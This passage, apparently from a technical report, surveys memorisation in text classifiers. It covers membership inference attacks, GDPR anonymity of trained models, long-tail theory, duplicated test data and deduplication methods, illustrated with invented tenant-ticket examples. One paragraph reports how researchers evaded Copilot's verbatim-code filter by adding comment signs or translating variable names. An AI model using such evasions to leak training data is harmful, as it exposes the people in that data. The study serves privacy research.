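On a test with equal numbers of training and non-training emails, the loose threshold would be 60% accurate and the strict one 52.5%. But only the strict one gives the contractor a reason to believe any particular result. Researchers therefore usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

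The last row is the attack's precision. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, recommend calculating it with a realistic value for $\pi$, the share of candidate texts that were in the training set:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

An attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing which texts the company used. Jebreel and Sánchez chose theirs from the reference models alone. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on image classifiers trained with standard measures against overfitting, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. Precision was 91% when one candidate in ten was a training image, and 67% when one in a hundred was. When the classifier started from a pretrained network, as a fine-tuned encoder does, the one-in-ten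 figure fell from 91% to 71%. They did not test text classifiers, but the difficulty of choosing a threshold would be the same.

### Results on text classifiers

An attacker can test a single text or everything one person wrote. *Improved Membership Inference Attacks Against Language Classification Models* (2023) describes testing a single text as usually harder. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models*, Shejwalkar, Inan and colleagues (2021) compared the two on transformer and recurrent text classifiers and found the attack on a person's texts significantly stronger. Novak and Abusaqer report that the success of this attack on Reddit and Amazon data depended partly on how much text each user had contributed.

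Pooling helps because weak evidence accumulates. Suppose a classifier's answer on each of a tenant's 20 tickets is only 1.2 times as likely if the company trained on that ticket as if it didn't. If the answers are independent, all 20 together are $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ times as likely if the company trained on all the tickets as if it trained on none. Real tickets by one person resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower.

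The most detailed recent results come from Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*. They fine-tuned language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters to flag harmful requests or signs of distress, mostly on 2,000 texts each. Their version of LiRA uses a single reference model, trained on different texts, and subtracts its log-probability for the label from that of the target. The table gives the results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, when they trained only adapters or all the weights:

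| Texts | Weights trained | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, reference model | Training texts found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Adapters | 0.518 | 0.625 | 14.3% |
| Single prompts | All | 0.697 | 0.867 | 49.1% |
| Long dialogues | Adapters | 0.505 | 0.578 | 11.8% |
| Long dialogues | All | 0.508 | 0.518 | 3.9% |
| Depression forum posts | Adapters | 0.511 | 0.606 | 14.0% |

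The loss threshold was close to useless except on single prompts with all weights trained. The reference model helped in every case, but results varied widely between tasks. The long dialogues were probably easy to classify without memorising any, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections.

By the usual definition, a 5% false-positive rate means that the attack flags 5% of the texts that were not in the training set. Hughes and colleagues explain it as if 5% of the flagged texts were false alarms. If equal numbers of training and non-training texts are tested, an attack that finds 14% of the training texts at this rate will have false alarms among 26% of the texts it flags.

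They then restricted the attack to the texts it was most likely to get right. These were the texts whose true label received the lowest probability from a third classifier, trained on separate data. For a classifier of emotional distress, this raised the share of distress conversations found 3.5-fold, to 19%, at a 5% false positive rate.

For the depression classifier, which separates posts on a depression forum from posts on four other mental-health forums, the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.867. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 31% of the selected training posts, up from 5% of all training posts. But this test used only 20 posts per label, so a single false alarm pushes the rate above 1%, and the 31% figure is very uncertain. The larger models and other tasks showed an effect in the same direction, which makes the direction more reliable than the size.

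Even if the figure is right, the attacker needs good prior information about which posts are likely to be in the training set. With a true positive rate of 31% and a false positive rate of 1%, 78% of the posts flagged as training examples would be correctly identified if one candidate in ten was in the training set, and 24% if one in a hundred was.

Text generators are easier to attack because they are trained to predict every word of the training text. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 46.7% of the news articles used to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, at a 1% false-positive rate. Where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong word, they check whether it still gives the right word a higher probability than the pretrained model does.

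### The link to memorisation scores

The memorisation score and the reference-model attack both compare models trained with a text to models trained without it. Suppose an attacker sees only the label the classifier outputs, and concludes that a text was in the training set whenever that label is correct. Over many training runs, the true-positive rate for that text is the probability that a model trained with it labels it correctly, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a model trained without it does. The difference between the two rates is exactly Feldman's memorisation score.

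The lift complaint scored 0.51 for its three copies together but only 0.04 for any one of them, so the contractor could hardly tell whether the company had used two copies or three.

A classifier's label probabilities reveal more about its training set than its labels alone. If training on a text raises the probability of its correct label from 90% to 99.9%, the classifier labels it correctly either way, so its memorisation score is near zero. An attacker with good reference models can still detect the change, so a low score doesn't prove that a text is safe from detection.

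An attack's average accuracy can hide the few texts that are exposed. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers on medical sentences in four languages, then measured memorisation and tested a membership inference attack. The attack was 59% accurate in English, 51% to 54% in Spanish and Italian, and 50% in French, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that French leaks least, but a few French sentences had memorisation scores above 0.15, higher than any they report for the other languages, and an attacker would look for those sentences. The ranking of languages is also weak evidence about real medical classifiers, because each language used a different pretrained model and the classifiers predicted only sentence length.

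### Who is most exposed

In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the attack worked best on the 10% of texts where the model had the lowest confidence in the true label, and performed close to chance on the 10% where it had the highest. Texts about controversial topics, where people disagree about what is harmful, were more exposed than texts about financial crime. But the exposed texts did not stand out from the others in a comparison of their vectors. This agrees with what Dentan and colleagues found for memorised exam questions.

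Rare circumstances can make a label hard to work out from the other data. Suppose a partially sighted tenant reports a broken corridor light, and staff mark the ticket urgent because the tenant cannot use the corridor safely in the dark. Hundreds of other tickets about lights are routine, so the classifier can fit this one only by memorising it. An outsider could then tell that this ticket was in the training set much more easily than they could for the routine ones, and an average AUC of 0.58 would not show that difference.

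The company cannot easily list such people. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their attack with different random seeds and found that the images flagged at the strictest thresholds changed greatly from run to run. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable, but a ranking from a single run still did not reliably identify the few most vulnerable images.

### What membership reveals

Membership alone can be sensitive when everyone in the dataset has something in common. Jebreel and colleagues give as examples the records of people with HIV or cancer, and data from mental-health studies or addiction treatment. Membership in a complaints dataset shows that someone complained, which a tenant may not want a contractor or landlord to know. Membership in a collection of public film reviews reveals much less.

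Jebreel and colleagues consider membership inference a weak threat in practice. They argue that an attack should be at least 95% precise when one candidate in ten is a training example, and should work with reasonable resources on accurate models that do not overfit. Below that precision, a person can plausibly deny having been in the data. They also argue that an attacker cannot be certain of someone's confidential details unless the training data cover the whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already known.

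This is a sensible standard for proof, but a person can be harmed without proof. If an insurer's estimate of the chance that an applicant attended an addiction clinic rises from 10% to 78%, the insurer may act on it. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that less precise results may give an attacker targets for further investigation.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. If a classifier trained on tenants' tickets is anonymous, the company can therefore run or sell it without treating the model itself as personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out when a model counts as anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always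 anonymous and requires authorities to judge each case.

The test requires an "insignificant" likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the extra information available to an attacker. In slides for a 2025 webinar, the EDPB described the same condition as extraction being "very unlikely".

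Both parts must hold for every person in the training data. A good average result is therefore not enough if the partially sighted tenant's ticket is exposed, and the Opinion lists the uniqueness of the training records among the factors to consider. It also lists membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks that companies may test against. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

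The Opinion gives no numerical threshold, so it does not settle whether a classifier counts as personal data if an attack finds 5% of its training texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Authorities should look for safeguards such as differential privacy, which limits how well any such attack can do. They may also expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use.

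The company has to document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. A customer who buys a classifier that is not anonymous also has obligations, and authorities should consider whether the customer made an appropriate check that the seller had not trained it on unlawfully processed personal data.

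## Does memorisation help or harm accuracy on new text?

Memorising a tenant's complaint can expose it to an outsider, but it may also help the classifier label the next unusual complaint correctly. Feldman argues that memorisation is unavoidable when many kinds of example are rare. Other researchers have found that memorisation inflates test scores, because test sets often contain copies of training texts. Both can be true, because a new complaint of a rare kind is not a copy of an old one.

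### The long-tail argument

Feldman starts from the fact that each label covers many kinds of example, some far more common than others. Urgent tickets include hundreds of leaks and lift failures, but perhaps only one bird trapped in an atrium. Collections of text and images typically have a long tail of such kinds, each of them rare, which together make up a good share of the data. The argument then runs as follows:

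1. A classifier often cannot label a kind of ticket reliably until its training set contains at least one ticket of that kind.
2. In a training set of $n$ tickets, many kinds occur exactly once. The classifier can fit such a ticket only by memorising its label, because no other ticket supplies it.
3. If the kind makes up about $1/n$ of all tickets, memorising the label is useful, because more tickets like it will probably arrive. If the kind is far rarer, memorising it gains almost nothing.
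4. Nobody can tell from a single ticket how common its kind is. A learner that wants the useful labels therefore has to memorise the useless ones too.

Suppose the company has 3,000 training tickets. In this invented example, 20% of all tickets belong to 600 rare kinds and 10% belong to 30,000 kinds that hardly ever recur:

| | Rare kinds | Near-unique kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 600 | 30,000 |
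| Share of all tickets, per kind | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once in training | about 221 | about 297 |
| Accuracy gained on new tickets by memorising those labels | 3.7 points | 0.05 points |

The last row assumes that a classifier without the memorised label guesses and is right half the time. More than half of the 518 memorised labels barely improve accuracy on new text, but ignoring all 518 would lower it by almost four points.

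Feldman's theorem gives the general form of this calculation. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, a learner's expected error is at least the best possible error plus

$$\tau_1 \times (\text{single examples it gets wrong}), \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that occurred once in training. In the ticket example it is about $0.43/n$. Feldman calculates at least $0.47/n$ for 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds that follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples then occur only once, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. If no kinds have a frequency near $1/n$, then $\tau_1$ is negligible and there is nothing to gain from fitting such examples.

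Real tickets almost never repeat exactly, so the argument also assumes that a classifier that fits one ticket of a kind becomes more accurate on others of that kind. Feldman calls this coupling. He proves it for linear classifiers in high dimensions when the kinds are distinct enough, but only expects it of neural networks. Coupling fails if the classifier fits the ticket about the trapped bird by its tenant's phone number, which won't help it classify the next ticket about a trapped bird.

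Feldman also answers an objection based on a 2017 study of image classifiers by Arpit and colleagues. They found that some training techniques make a network worse at fitting random labels without hurting its accuracy on true ones, which suggests that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman points out that with almost all of these techniques, the networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly. With the other two, the networks that fitted random labels better were also more accurate.

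*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features. A classifier that has memorised one ticket about a goods hoist and another about a smell of chlorine might do better on a ticket about a smell of chlorine in the goods hoist. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear whether the theory's proofs apply to typical datasets.

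### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on images by deleting the memorised examples and retraining. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for deleting the same number of random images.

The theory also predicts that particular memorised images help a network classify particular new ones. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made the network much more likely to classify a test image correctly. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended strongly on only one training image. Deleting the training images in the pairs lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%,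 which accounts for nearly all of the loss.

Zheng and Jiang ran the deletion test on text. They ranked the training examples by self-influence, deleted the highest-ranked ones, retrained DistilBERT five times and compared its average accuracy with the average after random deletions. On the SST-2 film reviews, deleting the most memorised 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while deleting a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. On sentence pairs and question topics, deleting memorised examples also lowered accuracy more than random deletion did at every share they tried, but they show those results only in a graph.

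The effect on SST-2 is small. When Zheng and Jiang deleted the 2,076 most memorised of the 6,920 training reviews, the classifier got about 26 more of the 1,821 test reviews wrong. Deleting the same number at random led to about 13 more errors. Both increases are small partly because a pretrained model needs few reviews to learn to tell praise from criticism.

The result fits the long-tail theory but is weaker evidence for it than the image pairs. The most memorised reviews tend to mix praise and criticism, and these may be more informative than another plain review such as "A mess". They could improve the classifier's general rule for weighing mixed evidence without representing a rare type of review. Zheng and Jiang did not check whether predictions on individual test reviews depended on individual training reviews, which would separate the two explanations.

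### Copies in the test set

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling their labelled texts and holding some back. If the texts include copies, some end up in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier can get those test texts right by memorising the labels it saw in training.

Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured the overlap between training and test texts by finding the most similar training text for each test text. Their clearest case is AIMed, a set of sentences from biomedical papers in which a model must decide whether two marked proteins interact. A sentence that names several proteins yields several examples, identical except for which two are marked. When the researchers split the examples at random, the average test example had a 73% overlap in three-word runs with its closest training example. When they kept all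 examples from one document on the same side of the split, the overlap fell to 21%, and the F1 scores of all three models they tested dropped by 13 to 14 points.

Film reviews gave a less clear result. A fine-tuned BERT was 85.0% accurate on the SST-2 test reviews least like any training review and 96.8% accurate on those most like one. But the first group was only 1.1% of the test set, or about 20 reviews. When Elangovan and colleagues divided the test set into four equal groups by similarity, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%. Their similarity measure, which compares word counts, scores "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as a perfect match, although the two have opposite labels.

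Social media contains many duplicates because people repost. In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found duplicates in 18 of 20 widely used datasets for tasks such as detecting rumours and offensive language. They fine-tuned BERT-type models with and without the training posts that matched a test post, and left the test set unchanged. They conclude that duplicates inflated the scores in 14 of 19 datasets, though mostly by less than two points. The exception was Twitter 16, a set of 818 posts about rumours, where F1 fell from 62.6 to 51.9 without exact copies and to 43.0 without near-duplicates. Removing posts also leaves less training data, which matters in a set this small. On five misinformation datasets, the models labelled about 99% of the duplicated test posts correctly.

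### Audits from 2026

Recent audits show that the problem persists, and that the number of copies does not predict how much they inflate the score.

*From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) examined SecretBench, a collection of code snippets for training classifiers to spot passwords and keys left in software. In the part the study used, 59% of the snippets had an exact duplicate and another 9% had a near-duplicate. The study compared testing on a random split of all the snippets with testing on snippets that had no duplicates.

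Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied a popular fake-news collection in which 19.4% of test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. The table compares the effects of copies. The Matthews correlation (MCC) is an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Texts | Classifier | Measure | Copies on both sides | Copies removed or kept apart |
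|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein pairs (Elangovan and colleagues) | BioBERT | F1 | 0.779 | 0.644 |
| Rumours, Twitter 16 (Mu and colleagues) | BERTweet | F1 | 0.626 | 0.430 |
| Code snippets (Soltaniani and Ghafari) | GraphCodeBERT | MCC | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Code snippets (Soltaniani and Ghafari) | Random forest | MCC | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Fake news (Verma) | Logistic regression | F1 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

On the code snippets, the large pretrained encoder lost much less accuracy than the random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. A model that can label a snippet from general patterns depends less on having seen a copy in training. The snippets without duplicates may also be harder, which could explain some of the loss.

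In Verma's experiment, dataset cues inflated the test score far more than memorised copies did. Without the duplicates the score barely moved, so the classifier must have been able to label most of the copied articles anyway. This doesn't support Verma's claim that roughly a fifth of the score reflects retrieval of memorised strings. The classifier could label the copied articles without memorising them because all the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, which gave each label its own house style. When Verma tested the classifiers on political statements from a different collection, they ranked true and false ones little better than chance.

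A search for similar wording can miss much of the overlap between training and test data. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, examined 262,276 Reddit posts in four categories, from anxiety to suicidal thoughts. More than 113,000 of these were copies that a program had altered by swapping in synonyms and deleting words, to enlarge the smaller categories. After a random split, 29.1% of the test posts were near-duplicates of a training post, but 50.2% came from the same original as a training post. Even among the test posts that passed the near-duplicate check, 30% shared an original with a training post. The schizophrenia category had grown from 500 posts to 35,000, and all of its test posts shared an original with a training post.

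Boulila and colleagues cite a study by Hammad and Rababah that measured the effect of a similar mistake. In that study, macro-F1, the average F1 over the labels, fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once Hammad and Rababah split the data by original post before adding copies. A few stray copies do much less harm. After Boulila and colleagues split their own data this way, removing another 199 suspicious test posts changed their score from 0.8436 to 0.8440.

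Overlap between training and test data can also vary greatly between labels. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that 35.2% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. The share was 82% for specifications and 7% for emails.

Public training data can overlap with benchmarks built by others. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) compared a public corpus for training decision models with the benchmarks developers use to test them. In ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts, 98% of the test items shared a run of 13 words with the corpus, as did 69% in ANLI. The share was below 5% in 38 other benchmarks. Fine-tuned models gained an average of 6.9 points over a simple baseline on the seven benchmarks with the most overlap, and 5.0 points on the others. The difference is modest, and the models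 may not have seen the answers to the overlapping items, because the shared words may come from the same source passage with a different question attached.

### Wrong labels

In Feldman's theory, whether a classifier should memorise a wrong label depends on how many similar examples the training set contains. If the staff wrongly mark a request for coffee beans as urgent, the classifier can learn the right label from the other requests for coffee beans, so memorising the wrong one doesn't help and may cause errors on similar requests.

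The ticket about the trapped bird is different because it is the only one of its kind. Its label may be wrong, but it is still the best available guess. Feldman extends the theorem to this case by multiplying the added error from not fitting by $\kappa$, the margin by which the given label is more likely to be right than any other. If 10% of the rare tickets have the wrong label, $\kappa$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the gain of 3.7 points in the example above falls to 2.9. If 50% have the wrong label, the gain disappears.

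Experiments with falsified labels mostly test harmful memorisation, because random changes fall largely on ordinary examples. In the image experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, the six-point loss combines the effect of memorising wrong labels with the effect of those labels making the general pattern harder to learn. The name-recognition experiment by Tänzer and colleagues separates the two effects better. Their BERT models lost almost no accuracy until they began to fit the wrong labels, so memorising those labels caused most of the damage.

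Copies can also have wrong labels. Mu and colleagues found two identical posts about Donald Trump in a dataset of political opinions, one labelled "neutral" and the other "against". If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the first will get the second wrong.

### Telling a rare case from a copy

The lift complaint shows how the benefits can be confused. Suppose a random split puts two of its three copies in the training set and one in the test set. Two copies are enough to teach the classifier the label, so the test score rises. But the higher score is little evidence that the classifier will correctly label a complaint from the next tenant who gets stuck in a lift and describes it in other words.

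Some of the best evidence for useful memorisation also comes partly from copies. Feldman and Zhang found that when one training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had a weaker link, and most of these showed similar but separate scenes. So part of the 2.5 points that the pairs contributed on CIFAR-100 came from copies, and part from the effect the theory describes. In SST-2, the average overlap in three-word runs between test and training reviews is only 1.4%, so copies probably explain little of the gap that Zheng and Jiang found.

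Memorisation scores alone cannot distinguish rare examples from training texts that have a copy in the test set. Zhang and colleagues found that text with many near-duplicates in the training set scores low, but a training text whose only copy is in the test set can score as high as a rare one. A better test would put each group of near-duplicates entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, then delete the most memorised training examples and retrain. If accuracy still fell by more than it does after random deletions, copies shared between the two sets could not be the reason. None of the text studies described here reports both steps.

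Whether copies of training examples belong in the test set also depends on how the classifier will be used. Elangovan and colleagues note that memorising is not necessarily a disadvantage in practice if the training data are large and varied enough. If the company's tenants often resend old complaints, a test set without copies would underestimate how many tickets the classifier labels correctly.

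## Does removing duplicates reduce memorisation?

Removing duplicates from the training data is easier to try than changing how the model trains. In text generators, it cuts recitation by a factor of ten or more. The case for doing it in classifiers is weaker, and by Feldman's definition it can even raise the memorisation score of the remaining copy.

### Finding the copies

The company can compare every pair of its 3,000 tickets, which takes about 4.5 million comparisons. Comparing every pair would be impractical for web collections with hundreds of millions of pages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses two faster methods.

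To find passages that repeat word for word, Lee and colleagues join all the texts into one long sequence and build a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every stretch that runs from some point in the sequence to its end. For "banana" the list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. In the same way, suffixes that begin with the same sentence end up side by side, so one pass down the list finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues delete repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

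Their other method finds near-duplicates by the share of five-token runs that two texts have in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Take two short versions of the lift complaint, counting words instead of tokens:

- lift stuck since the Tuesday inspection please send someone
- lift stuck since the Tuesday inspection please send an engineer

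The first has five five-word runs and the second has six. They share four, so there are 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 different runs, and the index is 4/7, or 0.57.

MinHash estimates this index without comparing the sets. A hash function gives every run a number that looks random, and the chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index. Lee and colleagues use 9,000 such numbers per text, and the chance that their method picks out a pair with index $s$ is

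$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}.$$

The probability that a pair of texts is selected as a possible match is 99.5% for a Jaccard index of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.6% for 0.57. The method then keeps only pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

These settings suit long web pages, and they would almost certainly miss the two lift complaints. Changing one word in the middle of a 60-word ticket leaves an index of 0.84, but the same kind of change lowers the index much more in a ten-word ticket. Lee and colleagues had a related problem with a collection of single news sentences. Nine in ten were shorter than 50 tokens, so the suffix array removed only 0.76% of the text, while MinHash found that 4.86% of the sentences were near-duplicates. A company with short tickets should use shorter runs and a lower threshold.

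### Results from text generators

Lee and colleagues worked mainly with C4, a collection of 360 million web pages. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence still occurred more than 61,000 times. They trained generators of 1.5 billion parameters on the original and on two cleaned versions, had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt, and measured how much of the output belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data:

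| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Training on the cleaned data did not make the models worse at predicting new text. They still copied some training text, however, and continued a text correctly more often when the original collection had contained duplicates of it, which suggests that the cleaning was not strict enough.

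Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested two of the same models, so their result is not independent confirmation. In a million samples, the model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training set, while the model trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

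They also found that several generators produced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. This explains why removing duplicates has such a large effect.

Counting copies in existing data can't show that repetition causes memorisation, because repeated web text is often boilerplate, which may be easier to recite for other reasons. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) therefore inserted new passages into the training data of Pythia generators. After training on a passage once, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite about 12 tokens of it, or about five if the words had been shuffled.

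Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran a similar test in fine-tuning, using email addresses and phone numbers that the model had to write out after some introductory text. In one experiment they trained a two-billion-parameter model on the same 50 secrets, varying the number of copies of each. The model reproduced none of them after one copy, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty.

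These experiments don't give a safe number of copies. At ten copies of each secret, two of the four models that Noor and colleagues compared revealed 64% and 88% of the secrets, while another revealed almost none until there were 20 copies. The rest of the training set matters too. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted codes four times each in the fine-tuning data of a 20-billion-parameter model. The median exposure of these codes was 3.4 when every code had four copies, and 13.3, the maximum, when other codes had different numbers of copies.

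### When repetition explains little

In hospital discharge summaries, by contrast, Szep and colleagues found that how often a personal name occurred in the training records explained 23.7% of the variance in how often a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B produced it. On their fitted line, 100 more occurrences of a name in training corresponded to only about five more in the output. Some of the most frequent names appeared in document headers, and the model memorised those only when the learning rate was ten times higher.

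This is weaker evidence against a role for repetition than it looks. It comes from one training run, and its counts include common surnames that the model would have written anyway. The 23.7% of variance explained also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is not negligible. But the test differs from the others in a way that matters for classifiers. The model was learning to write follow-up plans, and the names occurred only in its inputs, so it never had to produce them.

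Schwarzschild and colleagues added a name and a four-digit reference to some of the queries in Banking77, a set of customer queries labelled by what the customer wants. The model had to answer with the label, the name and the reference. When the query showed the reference, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, which is close to what a model with no memory of the reference would score. When the researchers blanked the reference out of the query, exposure reached its maximum by 16 copies. The model that could see the reference had learned to copy it from the query, and when the researchers substituted a new reference at test time, it copied that one every time.

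Models seem to memorise a repeated detail mainly when they need it to get the answer right. A classifier that labels tickets never has to output a phone number, however many tickets contain it, so it needs the number only if nothing else in the ticket predicts the label.

### What this means for a classifier

None of these studies measured memorisation scores in a text classifier before and after removing duplicates. The closest evidence comes from Elmahdy and colleagues, who planted canaries in BERT's training data. Their attack succeeded much less often with 10 copies of a canary than with 100, and needed supporting canaries even then.

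The lift complaint shows why the results from generators may not carry over to classifiers. In the invented figures, 92 of 100 classifiers label the complaint "urgent" when they train on all three copies, 80 when they train on one, and 41 when they train on none. Deleting two copies therefore removes only 12 of the 51 percentage points that training on the complaint adds. A classifier can get most of this effect from one copy, whereas a generator needs repetition to recite a long passage.

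Removing the duplicates raises the memorisation score of the remaining copy from 0.04 to 0.80 − 0.41 = 0.39, because no other copy now supplies the label. An engineer comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that the cleaning had increased memorisation. The classifier depends on the complaint slightly less than before, but the score now reflects that dependence. Removing duplicates is still worthwhile for a classifier, because it makes the scores and the test results easier to trust and stops one tenant's repeated complaint from counting three times.

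### What deduplication leaves behind

Removing duplicates doesn't reduce memorisation of a text that occurs only once. This limitation is fairly small for text generators. Huang and colleagues looked at the rare passages that the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters seemed to recite after one occurrence. More than half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and about a fifth were variants of common text that exact matching had failed to count. The limitation is larger for classifiers, because they have to memorise the labels of unique texts. Dankers and Titov's models fitted nearly all their false labels without duplicates of the mislabelled texts.

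Deduplication also misses paraphrases. A fourth complaint that reads "elevator out of order after this week's check" shares no run of words with the other three. The company could lower its threshold or compare meanings instead of words, but it would start merging complaints from different tenants about different lifts, and a classifier needs those varied examples.

Phrases shared by otherwise different texts are even harder to detect. Two 60-word tickets that have only the engineer's six words in common share two five-word runs out of 110, an index of 0.02, so no reasonable threshold would catch them. Such fragments do seem to matter for memorisation, at least in generators. Borkar and colleagues compared recited sequences with others that the pretrained model found equally easy to learn, and counted how often eight-token runs from the endings of both occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning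 data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median count was about 4,700 for recited sequences and 35 for the others. But if the company deleted every phrase that many tickets share, it would also delete "lift stuck", which the classifier uses to recognise urgent tickets.

### Filtering the output

A developer can stop a model from repeating its training data without changing that data. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this perfectly for text generators. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list of repeated training text, the filter makes the model choose a different one.

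The outputs became less similar to the training data, but some were still close copies with a changed spelling, a synonym or different spacing. The researchers also tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the game Quake when prompted normally. It wrote out the whole function when they put a comment sign at the start of each line, and a lightly altered version when they translated the variable names into French.

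They also counted the passages that unfiltered models recite exactly or almost exactly, and in the worst case found twice as many as when they counted only exact copies. They caution that their similarity threshold may include some texts that a person would not call copies.

A classifier has no text output to filter. The closest equivalent, refusing any query that matches a training ticket, would be worse than doing nothing. An outsider could avoid a refusal by changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday", and could learn from each refusal that the text was in the training set.

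### Removing what a model is likely to memorise

Instead of looking for copies, a developer can try to predict which texts a model will memorise and leave them out. Borkar and colleagues tried this for generators in November 2026, using their predictions from the pretrained model. They ranked the sequences in a fine-tuning set by predicted risk, removed those at the top and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the rest. The table shows the percentage of sequences it recited:

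| Collection | All data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 3.55 | 2.90 |
| Computer code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the top 10% made the model at most 1.6% worse at predicting new text of the same kind, measured by perplexity, and changed its accuracy on five standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 points. Most of these figures come from a single run.

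For code, removing the top 10% only halved the rate of recitation, even though the top 10% had contained 86% of the sequences that the model went on to recite in a separate test. This may be because the model recited other sequences once the flagged ones were gone.

Removing memorised examples probably harms classifiers more than text generators. The sequences that generators reproduce tend to be easy, repetitive text, and removing them lowers performance little. Classifiers memorise the labels they cannot predict from other examples, and deleting those examples lowers accuracy more than deleting random ones, as Zheng and Jiang found on film reviews.

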